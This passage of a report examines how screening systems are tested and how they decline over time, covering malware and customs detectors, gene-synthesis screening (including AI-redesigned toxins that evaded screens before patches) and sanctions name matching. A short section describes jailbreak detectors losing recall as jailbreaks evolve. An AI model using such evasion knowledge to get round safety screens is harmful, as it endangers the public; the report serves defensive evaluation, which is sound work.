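Penn and Patty call the people who pass "positives", but the formula here follows screening usage, where positives are the people flagged. The false positive rate matters because people gain less from being honest if honest people also get flagged. A screen has no deterrent effect if it flags everyone or no one.

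Balanced accuracy is a better guide to deterrence than accuracy is, because recall minus the false positive rate equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, recall exceeds the false positive rate by 64 percentage points at the "suspicious" threshold and by about 20 at the "friendly" one. The suspicious threshold should therefore deter spies much more strongly, even though its accuracy is 84.0%, compared with 99.5% for the friendly threshold.

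Pursuing accuracy can encourage rule-breaking. In one of Penn and Patty's invented examples, the most accurate rule labels 87% of people correctly, but only 7% of people comply. Another rule is 85% accurate, and 91% comply. The first rule rewards people for looking non-compliant, and once nearly everyone breaks the rules, it is easy to guess who is breaking them. In another example, people can also cheat by imitating compliance more easily than they could comply. Two rules there have similar accuracy, 61% and 62%, but 35% of people cheat under the first and 21% under the second. These figures are calculated from a model, not observed in real screens. The model has only one screen, so it can't show displacement.

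### Should companies publish their error rates?

Without published error rates, customers and regulators can't tell a good screen from a poor one, and the owner of a poor one has less reason to improve it. Deterrence also depends on what people believe about recall. But an opponent could use the same figures to pick the weakest supplier. Suppose nine suppliers miss 1% of dangerous orders and a tenth misses 10%. Someone who picks a supplier at random has a 1.9% chance of success on the first attempt, compared with 10% for someone who has read the figures.

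Research on secrecy mostly concerns the screening rule itself. Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn about them from decisions, but they accept that some classifiers may need it to work well. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, find that hiding a rule can increase its errors. In their example, a bank designs its rule on the assumption that loan applicants will know it, then keeps it secret. Applicants guess wrongly about what the bank wants, and some who deserve a loan don't get one. In experiments with loan data, secrecy most harmed people with few social connections to learn from. In some cases, however, it reduced errors. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, consider a designer who releases true but incomplete information about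 the rule.

These results carry over only partly to gene synthesis. The bank's losses come from honest applicants who would have adjusted correctly if they had known the rule, whereas a DNA supplier worries mainly about helping dishonest customers. An opponent also learns much less from an error rate than from a rule. An overall recall of 98.7% shows that most attempts fail, but not which ones succeed. A breakdown by type of order would be far more useful to both an opponent and a regulator.

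A reasonable compromise is to publish each supplier's overall recall, false positive rate and the chance that an opponent gets past the screen within a stated number of attempts, and to show the breakdown by kind of order only to regulators and independent auditors. The published figures would still help an opponent find the weakest supplier, so regulators should probably see them first and give that supplier time to improve. The public would have to trust the auditors about the weak spots, since overall recall can be high even when a few kinds of dangerous order easily get past the screen.

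## Why does a screen that passed its test get worse over time?

A screen can get worse even if nobody is trying to get past it. Customers order different things, trade moves to other countries and governments change their lists, but the software still applies the patterns it had when it was tested. Engineers call these changes drift. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes natural drift, in which honest customers change their behaviour, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters respond to the screen. Both make an old test result a poorer guide to the screen's current performance.

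### Three kinds of drift

The mix of cases can change. If a new kind of vaccine research becomes popular, a DNA supplier will receive more harmless orders that resemble parts of dangerous viruses, and its screen's false positive rate will rise. The dangerous orders can change too. A screen that recognises some toxins better than others will lose recall if demand shifts to the ones it recognises poorly.

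The base rate can change. When a war starts, more front companies may try to buy missile parts, which would raise the share of export applications that are dangerous. If the new dangerous applications look like earlier ones, recall and the false positive rate stay the same but precision rises.

What counts as dangerous can also change. When a government adds a shipping company to its sanctions list, a previously harmless payment to that company becomes a positive. A new export rule can change the correct answer for a type of machine tool, and a new technology can change it for a common material by giving that material a dangerous use. Until someone updates the screen, it gives these cases the same scores as before.

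Researchers call a change in the correct answers real drift, and a change in the cases alone virtual drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of ways to detect drift, also classifies it by speed, for example as abrupt, gradual or recurring. A list update is abrupt, but the operator knows its date and can prepare. When what customers order changes gradually, nothing prompts the operator to run a new test.

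### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a bank screens a million payments a month with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. At first, 1,000 of the payments are dangerous. The other columns show two things that might happen later.

| | At first | Fewer dangerous payments, same screen | More dangerous payments, worse screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous payments | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
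| Recall | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 900 | 90 | 900 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1,000 | 998 |
| Missed payments | 100 | 10 | 1,100 |
| Precision | 47% | 8% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 99.89% | 99.90% | 99.79% |

When dangerous payments become rarer, precision falls from 47% to 8%. The bank's reviewers may well conclude that the software is broken, even though it works as it did before.

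When dangerous payments double and recall halves, reviewers get about as many alarms as before and the same share are real, so they notice nothing. But the bank now misses 11 times as many dangerous payments. Precision is therefore a poor warning of drift, even though the bank can measure it every month.

### Testing on the past with help from the future

The standard evidence on drift comes from malware detection, where researchers have archives of dated programs going back many years. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to retest two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid.

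Researchers had usually tested such detectors by cross-validation. They shuffled all the apps, trained the detector on nine-tenths of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every app had been used in a test. Because shuffling ignores dates, a detector can be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. This makes the test too easy, because malware comes in families of similar programs, and a detector trained on one member of a family will often recognise the others. In real use, it has to detect malware from new families that had no members in its training data.

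Pendlebury and colleagues compared cross-validation with a test that kept the data in time order, as in real use, training on data from 2014 and testing on data from 2015 and 2016. The accuracy figures below are calculated from their error counts.

| | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with shuffled dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| F1 when tested on later apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Precision on later apps (monthly average) | 75% | 77% |
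| Recall on later apps (monthly average) | 48% | 20% |
| Accuracy on later apps | about 93% | about 92% |

MaMaDroid missed four-fifths of the later malware, yet most of its alarms were real and its accuracy was about 92%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 90%. Testing with shuffled dates can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong detector. A third detector, based on deep learning, seemed about as good as Drebin in that test but did better over the two later years, with an average F1 of 0.64.

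Tests of this kind were common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, looking for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. In 73% of them there was at least some data snooping, meaning that the developers used information they wouldn't have had in practice. Shuffling dates is one form of data snooping, but so is trying out a detector on the test set before the final test, so the share of papers that ignored time may be lower than 73%. The reviewers asked 135 of the papers' authors for comments, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the ten mistakes.

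Arp and colleagues also showed how much a result can depend on the mix of cases. They first tested Drebin on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with ones from Google's store. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector was partly recognising where an app came from. A sanctions screen that had learned a similar shortcut, such as linking danger to one country's banks, could fail as soon as the money moved through another country.

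### What later work found

Data snooping still happens. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined security research that uses large language models and checked for data leakage, in which a model has already had access to material from its test. Leakage was definitely present in over 20% of papers and probably present in more than another 20%. It is hard to rule out when a model has trained on much of the web.

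The largest recent malware test found a steeper decline than Pendlebury and colleagues did. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. These are the average results for the type that did best at first:

| Test period | Miss rate | False positive rate |
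|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (months held back from training) | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate halved while the miss rate rose almost fortyfold, so tracking false alarms would not have revealed the decline. Most of the decline had already happened by 2016 and 2017, which matters because no company would run a detector for a decade without an update. But results varied widely from year to year, and the same type of detector declined less on an older collection of apps, where its miss rate rose from 22% to 48%.

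Testing in date order isn't enough to determine how fast a detector will decline. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two collections of apps from the same years, both of which followed the rules Pendlebury and colleagues had proposed. All five scored consistently higher on one collection than on the other. The compilers of that collection had counted an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, compared with four for the other collection. The higher threshold probably left out the malware that is hardest to recognise, which may be one reason for the higher scores.

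Inaccurate dates can also hide some of a detector's decline. Chow and colleagues found that the creation date stored in an app is often far from the date people could first download it. When they sorted apps by creation date, the five detectors seemed stable through 2017 and 2018, but all five declined more when they used the date an archive had collected each app. Pendlebury and colleagues had used creation dates, so even their time-ordered results may be too favourable.

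Drift is also faster in some domains than in others. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, found it less pronounced in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. A rate of decline measured on phone malware therefore can't be assumed to hold for gene orders.

Detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to ignore its safety rules, are more similar to the screens in this report. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Recall was still 94.5%, but the miss rate was 27 times as high. Piet and colleagues assumed that people were not designing jailbreaks to defeat this detector, so the decline could be faster if they did.

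### Why an operator may not notice

An operator needs to know which recent cases were dangerous to see a decline in recall, and that information often arrives late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether an app is malicious. Arp and colleagues advise researchers to wait until labels are stable. A company that follows this advice trains its detector on cases that are at least a year old, while one that trains sooner accepts more wrong labels. If a screen misses a dangerous gene order, the operator may never learn that the order was dangerous.

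Retraining can make the problem worse. Kim, Mai and colleagues describe how this happens in customs offices, most of which can inspect only a small share of imports, say 1% to 5%. Their study, *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2020), follows a cycle of four steps:

1. The software scores every import.
2. Officers inspect the imports with the highest scores.
3. The results of the inspections become new training data.
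4. Engineers retrain the software, and the cycle starts again.

If a new type of fraud gets a low score, officers don't inspect it, so it never enters the training data as fraud, and the retrained software gives it a low score again. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The officers keep finding the old types of fraud, so the software seems to work. If the office records every uninspected import as honest, the new fraud even enters the training data as an example of honest trade.

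*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about insurance-style claims. If investigators always choose the most suspicious claims, learning can be statistically inconsistent, meaning the estimates may never approach the truth however much data comes in.

### What random inspections achieved

Customs data offer a rare chance to measure this effect. Three African countries had inspected nearly all their imports for years, so Kim and colleagues knew which ones were fraudulent, including those that software would have let through. They simulated each country cutting inspections to 10% of imports and retraining its software every week on the results. In one version, the countries inspected only the imports with the highest scores, and in another they picked a tenth of their inspections at random instead.

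| Country | Revenue secured with no random inspections | Revenue secured with a tenth at random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The percentages are shares of the maximum revenue that the same number of inspections could have secured. Trade patterns in country T changed quickly. For example, the main source of one type of product shifted from two countries to a third within a few years. Kim and colleagues estimate that the random inspections themselves brought in only about 1% of revenue, so nearly all the gain came from what the software learned from them.

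Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the exercise with simpler software and a fourth country, C. By the last six months in country T, software that always chose the highest scores was finding slightly less fraud than entirely random inspections would have. This was because it did poorly on imports by new importers, securing 1.1% of the possible revenue from them, compared with 13.2% for a method that included random inspections and adjusted their number over time.

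The best share of random inspections was 20% in country C, 10% in country T and zero in the other two. In country M, the adjustable method achieved 87% of the best possible precision in the last six months, compared with 96% for always choosing the highest scores. The adjustable method lost precision by guarding against a change in trade that didn't happen, but an office can't know in advance whether it will need that protection.

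These results are encouraging for customs but transfer poorly to rarer dangers. Between 1.6% and 8.2% of imports in the four countries were fraudulent, so random inspections regularly turned up new fraud. If one DNA order in 100,000 were dangerous, a supplier that investigated 1,000 random orders a month would find a dangerous one about every eight years. It could learn a good deal about new kinds of harmless orders, which would help reduce false alarms, but almost nothing about new kinds of dangerous ones.

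It takes less work to label only the cases that the software is least sure about. Pendlebury and colleagues tried this with Drebin over two years. Labelling 1% of new apps, 709 in all, raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82, still below the 0.91 it scored with shuffled dates. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling 709 apps takes nine days and labelling all of them takes about 900. But *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) warns that such methods can miss drift in cases unlike those that staff normally check, and that random sampling is better at catching it.

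Piet and colleagues updated their jailbreak detector without new human labels. Each week, the detector labelled the latest prompts and trained on its own labels. This reduced its miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as having people label everything. It probably worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector recognised most new versions and could learn from them. Piet and colleagues say that the method fails when a jailbreak is completely new. They propose a separate monitor for those, which missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1% at a false positive rate of 1%) but found some that the self-training detector had missed.

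### Watching the scores

An operator can also compare the scores or other features of this month's cases with last month's, which needs no labels and few resources. Mai and colleagues calculated a drift score between 0 and 1 from the difference between new imports and those of the previous four weeks. In country T, the software that made no random inspections tended to perform worse when the drift score was higher (a correlation of −0.55). The correlation was weaker in country C (−0.23).

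An operator can't tell from the drift score whether a change matters. The score settled at about 0.2 in both country C and country N, yet random inspections helped in C and not in N. A change in the law doesn't affect the scores. And when positives are very rare, their number hardly affects the overall pattern of scores. If dangerous orders rose from ten in a million to 100 in a million, only 90 scores in a million would be different. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), another survey, concludes that real drift can hardly be detected without any labels.

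### Retesting

The most direct check is a new test on cases more recent than any in the training data. Any other information used in the test has to match the date of each case. A bank that tests a screen on last year's payments, for example, needs the sanctions list as it stood on the day of each payment, because today's list includes names that nobody could have checked then. Engineers also have to hold back recent cases they would like to train on, and wait for those cases to be labeled.

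A single test of this kind may still give a lucky result. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year in turn and tested them on the following year, and on one of their two collections the results varied greatly by year. Repeating the test from several starting dates gives a supplier a range instead of a single figure, though the range covers only changes that have already happened.

Operators should also retest after every update to a list or a model, even if someone else made the update. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* includes "upstream models" among the sources of drift, since a screen that relies on another model's output can change when that model does. Rerunning the old test cases is quick and will show whether the update has broken something that used to work, but not whether the screen handles new list entries.

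Suppose a bank's test set has 3,000 sanctioned names and the screen catches 2,970 of them, or 99%. The government then adds 50 names, and a fault makes the screen miss all of them. Recall on the old test set is still 99%. With the new names included, it falls to 97.4%, which might not worry anyone. The bank would find the fault only by measuring recall on the 50 new names separately, where it is 0%. Somebody has to write those test cases each time the list changes. Even if the screen caught all 50, its true miss rate on names of that kind could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

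## What do published tests of gene-order screening show?

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft realised that AI design programs could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins in forms that screening software often missed. They worked with the software's developers to measure the problem and fix most of it, and reported that the updated tools detected 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Results from other tests of gene-order screening include accuracy above 97% and a rate of one false alarm in 5,000 orders. All these figures measure only the software's check of the sequence, which is the first step in deciding whether to ship an order.

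### How suppliers check an order

The software compares both the ordered DNA and the protein it encodes with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes. Under the "best match" rule that US guidance has recommended since 2010, an order is a concern if its closest match is a regulated organism or toxin. An expert then has to judge what the match means, because dangerous bacteria also carry many genes unrelated to disease. Staff also check the customer, as Acelas and colleagues describe.

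*Beyond sequence similarity* calls the sequence check a rule-out test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is safe. In practice it can rule out only known dangerous sequences and their close variants. The customer check is an independent safeguard but not a substitute, and it has had less attention. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, who worked on the 2010 guidance for the FBI, recalls that the group had to work out what people were ordering and with what intent. It drew up lists and screens for the orders but did much less about intent. Published tests also tend to focus on sequences rather than customers. Covert test orders, which test the whole process, have found gaps that a test of the software alone would not reveal.

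### What is voluntary and what is required

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009, voluntarily follow a common protocol and screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

The White House policy of November 2026 will change this for federally funded buyers. Their suppliers will have to screen every order with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check the customer, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Until now, suppliers have mainly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that suppliers with only private customers will have little reason to bear the cost. It wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every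 supplier.

The British government has published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which is not legally binding. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law.

The European Commission described national screening rules in the EU as "divergent or absent" when it proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. The act would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines that make DNA, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported that health ministers held their first policy debate on the act only in June 2026.

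In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign suppliers to adopt American screening rules to keep access to the US market, and recommends aligning those rules with international standards. The relevant standard is ISO 20688-2 (2024), which covers synthesized genes. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a legal requirement would also make screening more cost-effective, since careful suppliers would no longer compete with careless ones and could share economies of scale.

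### How many ordinary orders raise an alarm

The best public evidence on real orders comes from SecureDNA, a free screening system. Its developers ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the US, Europe and China had already made for customers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* breaks down the few that raised an alarm:

| What the system matched | Share of all sequences |
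|---|---|
| Unregulated viruses that can infect people (alert only) | 0.455% |
| Harmless genes from regulated microbes (alert only) | 0.133% |
| Controlled viruses, toxins and similar (refuse without authorization) | 0.253% |
| Related but uncontrolled viruses, wrongly marked for refusal | 0.019% |

The last row shows the false alarm rate of one in 5,000, or 30 sequences in all. Counting only refusals, precision was about 93%. It was this high because any controlled sequence counted as a positive, and about one order in 400 contained one. If only orders from people who meant harm counted as positives, there may have been none, and precision would then be zero.

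The developers also report no misses among the roughly 400 controlled sequences in these orders. By the rule of three, a miss rate of up to 0.75% remains possible. And if the developers looked for controlled sequences only among those the system had flagged, verification bias alone would guarantee zero misses.

Other systems appear to flag more. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, put the flagged share at under 5% for most order streams. The next table applies the estimate of £73 per customer check to a million orders, assuming each order contains one sequence.

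| Share flagged | Alarms | Cost of customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% (SecureDNA, refusals only) | 2,700 | about £200,000 |
| 0.85% (SecureDNA, all alarms) | 8,500 | about £620,000 |
| 5% (upper limit for most order streams) | 50,000 | £3.65 million |

At £0.53 each, sequence checks on all one million orders would cost £530,000. If the software flags more than about 0.7% of orders, the supplier spends more on following up alarms than on the checks themselves. *ADAPT*, an article on a programme for detecting AI-enabled biological threats, says that expensive follow-up of false alarms hinders wider adoption of screening. Laird and colleagues add that tired reviewers may let a dangerous order through.

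### Six tools on the same test

Laird and colleagues also ran the most open comparison of screening software so far. NIST assembled 999 short DNA sequences, 499 from regulated bacteria and viruses and 500 from harmless ones, and removed the labels. Six tools then classified the sequences. The published results identify the tools only by letter. The last column below shows the accuracy calculated for each tool if its error rates stayed the same and one order in 100,000 were dangerous.

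| Tool | Miss rate | False positive rate | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| B | 3.4% | 0.0% | 98.3% | nearly 100% |
| C | 0.4% | 2.2% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| D | 0.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| E | 4.8% | 0.6% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

On the test, tools B and D have almost the same accuracy, but B missed 17 dangerous sequences and D missed one. On the realistic stream, B would have the highest accuracy of the six tools and D the lowest, so a supplier that chose by accuracy would buy B despite its extra misses. That choice would save money, because D would flag about 33,000 harmless orders in a million. B raised no false alarms on the test's 500 harmless sequences, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million. The harmless sequences also came from only ten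 organisms, so real orders could produce quite different false-alarm rates.

NIST proposed a pass mark of 95% recall and 75% accuracy, which all six tools passed easily. Laird and colleagues chose these marks out of concern about missed dangerous sequences. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool with 95% recall would reach 75% accuracy even if it flagged 45% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million orders would lead to 450,000 customer checks, costing nearly £33 million. The accuracy requirement excludes a tool that flags everything, which would score 50%, but it does little to protect a supplier from false alarms. Suppliers will need a separate limit on the false positive rate if NIST keeps this pass mark in the standards it is to write under the November policy.

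The recall requirement is also looser than it seems. Laird and colleagues consider 200 dangerous sequences enough for the official test. A tool that missed ten of them would just pass, but its true miss rate could be between about 2.4% and 9%.

The six tools in the NIST test rarely missed the same dangerous sequence, which is more encouraging than the earlier evidence on shared errors. Of the dangerous sequences, 43 were missed by at least one tool, but only three were missed by two, and a majority vote of the six got all 999 sequences right. A supplier that ran two tools and investigated anything either one flagged would probably miss very few sequences like these. However, NIST deliberately chose unambiguous cases. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compared four screening systems on a broader collection of 1.1 million sequences, including uncontrolled relatives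 of controlled pathogens. The four systems agreed on just over 80% of them, compared with 92% for the six tools in the NIST test.

Many of the disagreements were about definitions. An older version of one tool misclassified 138 sequences that all six current versions got right. Its recall was already high, so most of these errors must have been false alarms. After its developers compared definitions with other groups and revised its database, the tool performed as well as the rest. Suppliers can therefore sometimes reduce false alarms without accepting more misses, but part of this improvement came from the tool's definition of "dangerous" moving closer to the tester's.

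### The Microsoft study

None of those 999 sequences was disguised. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested sequences that software had altered in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used three openly available AI programs to produce 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern. Most of the 72 were toxins and a few came from viruses, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*. Four developers of screening software then ran the variants through their tools.

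The researchers used another AI program to predict each variant's shape, without making any of the proteins. They then divided the variants into those more and less likely to work, reasoning that a protein that keeps its shape is more likely to keep its function.

The tools had flagged nearly all of the natural proteins, but they did much worse on the variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that "not all" of the tools could reliably detect the redesigned sequences. AIChE counts hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences that got through, while Microsoft's summary mentions thousands of variants, probably because one count covers only the variants judged more likely to work. The developers then wrote patches, and average detection of these more likely variants rose to 97%.

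### What the 97% is a share of

The 97% is the share of likelier-to-work variants that a tool flagged, averaged over the tools, not the share of all 76,080 variants or of dangerous orders. A computer predicted which variants would work, so some of those the tools caught may be harmless, as may some they missed. The tools may be safer than 97% suggests if the missed variants resemble the original proteins least and are therefore less likely to work, but less safe if the shape predictions rejected some variants that would work.

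An average across tools hides the weakest one, which matters if a person can choose the supplier. Three tools that each catch 99% and a fourth that catches 91% also average 97%, but the fourth misses 9%.

The average also covers 72 very different proteins. Like other synthetic positives, variants of one protein are not independent tests. If each protein had the same number of variants, and the tools caught every variant of 70 proteins and none of the other two, recall would be 97.2%. A supplier would want to know whether the misses were spread across many proteins or concentrated in a few.

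The 97% also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose a tool with 97% recall screens the million orders of the running example, ten of them dangerous. About 0.5% of its alarms would be real if it had tool F's false positive rate from the NIST test, and only 0.03% if it had tool D's. A patch that makes software flag subtler resemblances could easily raise the false positive rate, so a supplier should measure both recall and the false positive rate again after installing it.

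### What the repaired tools did next

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error when they tested the four repaired tools on shorter stretches of the redesigned genes. US guidance had long set 200 nucleotides as the minimum length to screen, and was moving to 50. Two tools performed about as well on the shorter sequences as on whole genes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the last two did better.

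The study summarizes each tool by its Matthews correlation, which ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 at 50 nucleotides. A supplier can't tell from that number alone whether a weaker tool misses too many dangerous sequences or flags too many harmless ones, and the two faults need opposite fixes. The number also depends heavily on the share of dangerous sequences, which was 84% in this test (5,505 dangerous and 1,036 harmless). A tool with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate would score about 0.80 on that mix. On the stream with ten dangerous orders in a million, the same tool would score 0.009 and raise 100,000 false alarms.

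The follow-up used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole genes. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of length, but the results can't show how the tools handle the variants that most of them missed the first time.

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired tools are effective against the design programs now in wide use, but they expect this to change. The tools look for resemblance to known sequences, and a future program might design a working protein that hardly resembles anything known. Screening software would then have to predict what a protein does, and no such system is ready for use.

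### How much danger does the study show?

Outside experts mostly took the study as a timely warning. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called the risk one "we must take seriously", but said that turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Krasnogor thought many of the variants might be impossible to make in practice, a limitation the study acknowledges. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire said the risk was something to be aware of but "not to be alarmed about".

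The 2026 follow-up cites laboratory experiments in which researchers redesigned harmless proteins, made them and tested whether they still worked. The results suggested that current design programs may not be good enough to produce a protein that both keeps its function and gets past the repaired screening tools. Harmless proteins are a safe but imperfect stand-in for toxins.

The other reassurance is that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to James Diggans, a co-author of the *Science* study who works for the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported his remark from the study's press briefing. Diggans is in a good position to know how rarely a supplier finds a malicious order, but the count leaves out any order that the screens missed. Before the patches, those could have included redesigned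 proteins like the ones in the study. It is still more likely that few people have tried, because anyone who got an order through would have a lot of work left to do.

### Who may see the data

The Microsoft team borrowed its approach to publication from computer security. Before making the weakness public, it informed the IGSC and biosecurity experts in US federal agencies, and worked with the developers on patches. It then published the paper but withheld the most sensitive material, including the redesigned sequences. Researchers must apply for access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a neutral third party, which grants it in tiers. The data from the 2026 follow-up are also available only on request through IBBIS.

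These restrictions make the 97% harder to check, since an outside statistician must apply for access before finding out whether the misses cluster in a few proteins. NIST, by contrast, published its test set of natural sequences. For its monthly official tests, it will use new sequences and not reveal which ones count, so that a supplier can't just prepare for the published ones.

The published table uses anonymous names for the tools, so an opponent can't look up the weakest one. But a supplier that wants to replace tool E with tool F also can't tell which products they are, and would have to ask the developers or test the products itself.

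Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants to preserve some of this uncertainty. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists four goals for 2030. One is that a bad actor can't easily identify the suppliers that might let an order through. Two others are that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Both percentages are shares of companies, not orders. The industry could meet the 80% target while nearly a fifth of suppliers did not screen both, and safety would then depend partly on nobody finding out which ones.

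## What do published tests of sanctions and export screening show?

Governments publish the names that banks have to look for, so sanctions screening looks easier than gene-order screening, but people write the same name in several ways, and many people share a name. In one detailed public test, two Federal Reserve staff members found that AI language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional software and detected 11% more matches. However, half the pairs in their test were true matches, while almost none of the payments a bank screens are. Regulators have found failures in real use that a test of name matching would not reveal. Nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of AI screening for exports.

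### How software compares names

Banks' software often uses fuzzy matching, which gives two names a similarity score, for example from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, describe several ways to calculate the score. A common one counts the edits (inserting, deleting or replacing one character) that turn one name into the other:

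similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer name)

Three names from their test data show why this is difficult. "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellat Ins. Co." are the same company, while "Mellot Insurance Corp." is a different one. Compared with "Mellat Insurance Company" by this formula, "Mellat Ins. Co." scores 54 (11 edits) and "Mellot Insurance Corp." scores 79 (five edits). With a threshold of 75, the software would flag the wrong company and miss the right one. If it first expanded the abbreviations, the right company would score 100 and the wrong one 71.

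Other methods give more weight to the start of a name, or sort the words alphabetically so that their order doesn't matter. The weighted ratio runs several methods and, after small adjustments, keeps the highest score. This catches more true matches, because only one method has to give the name a high score, but it does little to reduce false alarms.

An alarm is only a possible match, so a reviewer must compare other details, such as dates of birth and addresses, to decide whether the customer is the person on the list. Language models can do some of this work. OpenSanctions runs an open database of sanctioned people and politicians, and its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes using two models to decide whether two records refer to the same person. One model proposes an answer, the other looks for reasons to reject it, and a person decides if they disagree. Conventional software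 gave two Austrian local politicians a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, but a model identified that they served in different villages, Schlins and Schruns. Models have also made mistakes, such as rating it doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister. OpenSanctions gives no error rates, and two models can agree on a wrong answer.

### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield started with 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from the lists of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions. They compared each of these 689 entries with four others, making 2,756 comparisons. Their own invented example shows the four types:

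| Compared with "ABC International Ltd." | Type | Should it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| ABC International Ltd. | Identical | Yes |
| ABC Int'l Limited | Same organisation, written differently | Yes |
| A&C International LLC | Similar name, different organisation | No |
| Main Street Bank | Obviously different | No |

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the two kinds of close variant in small batches, and the researchers checked them. They then tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families. Each model scored one pair at a time from 0 to 100. The results are averages over thresholds from 80 to 95.

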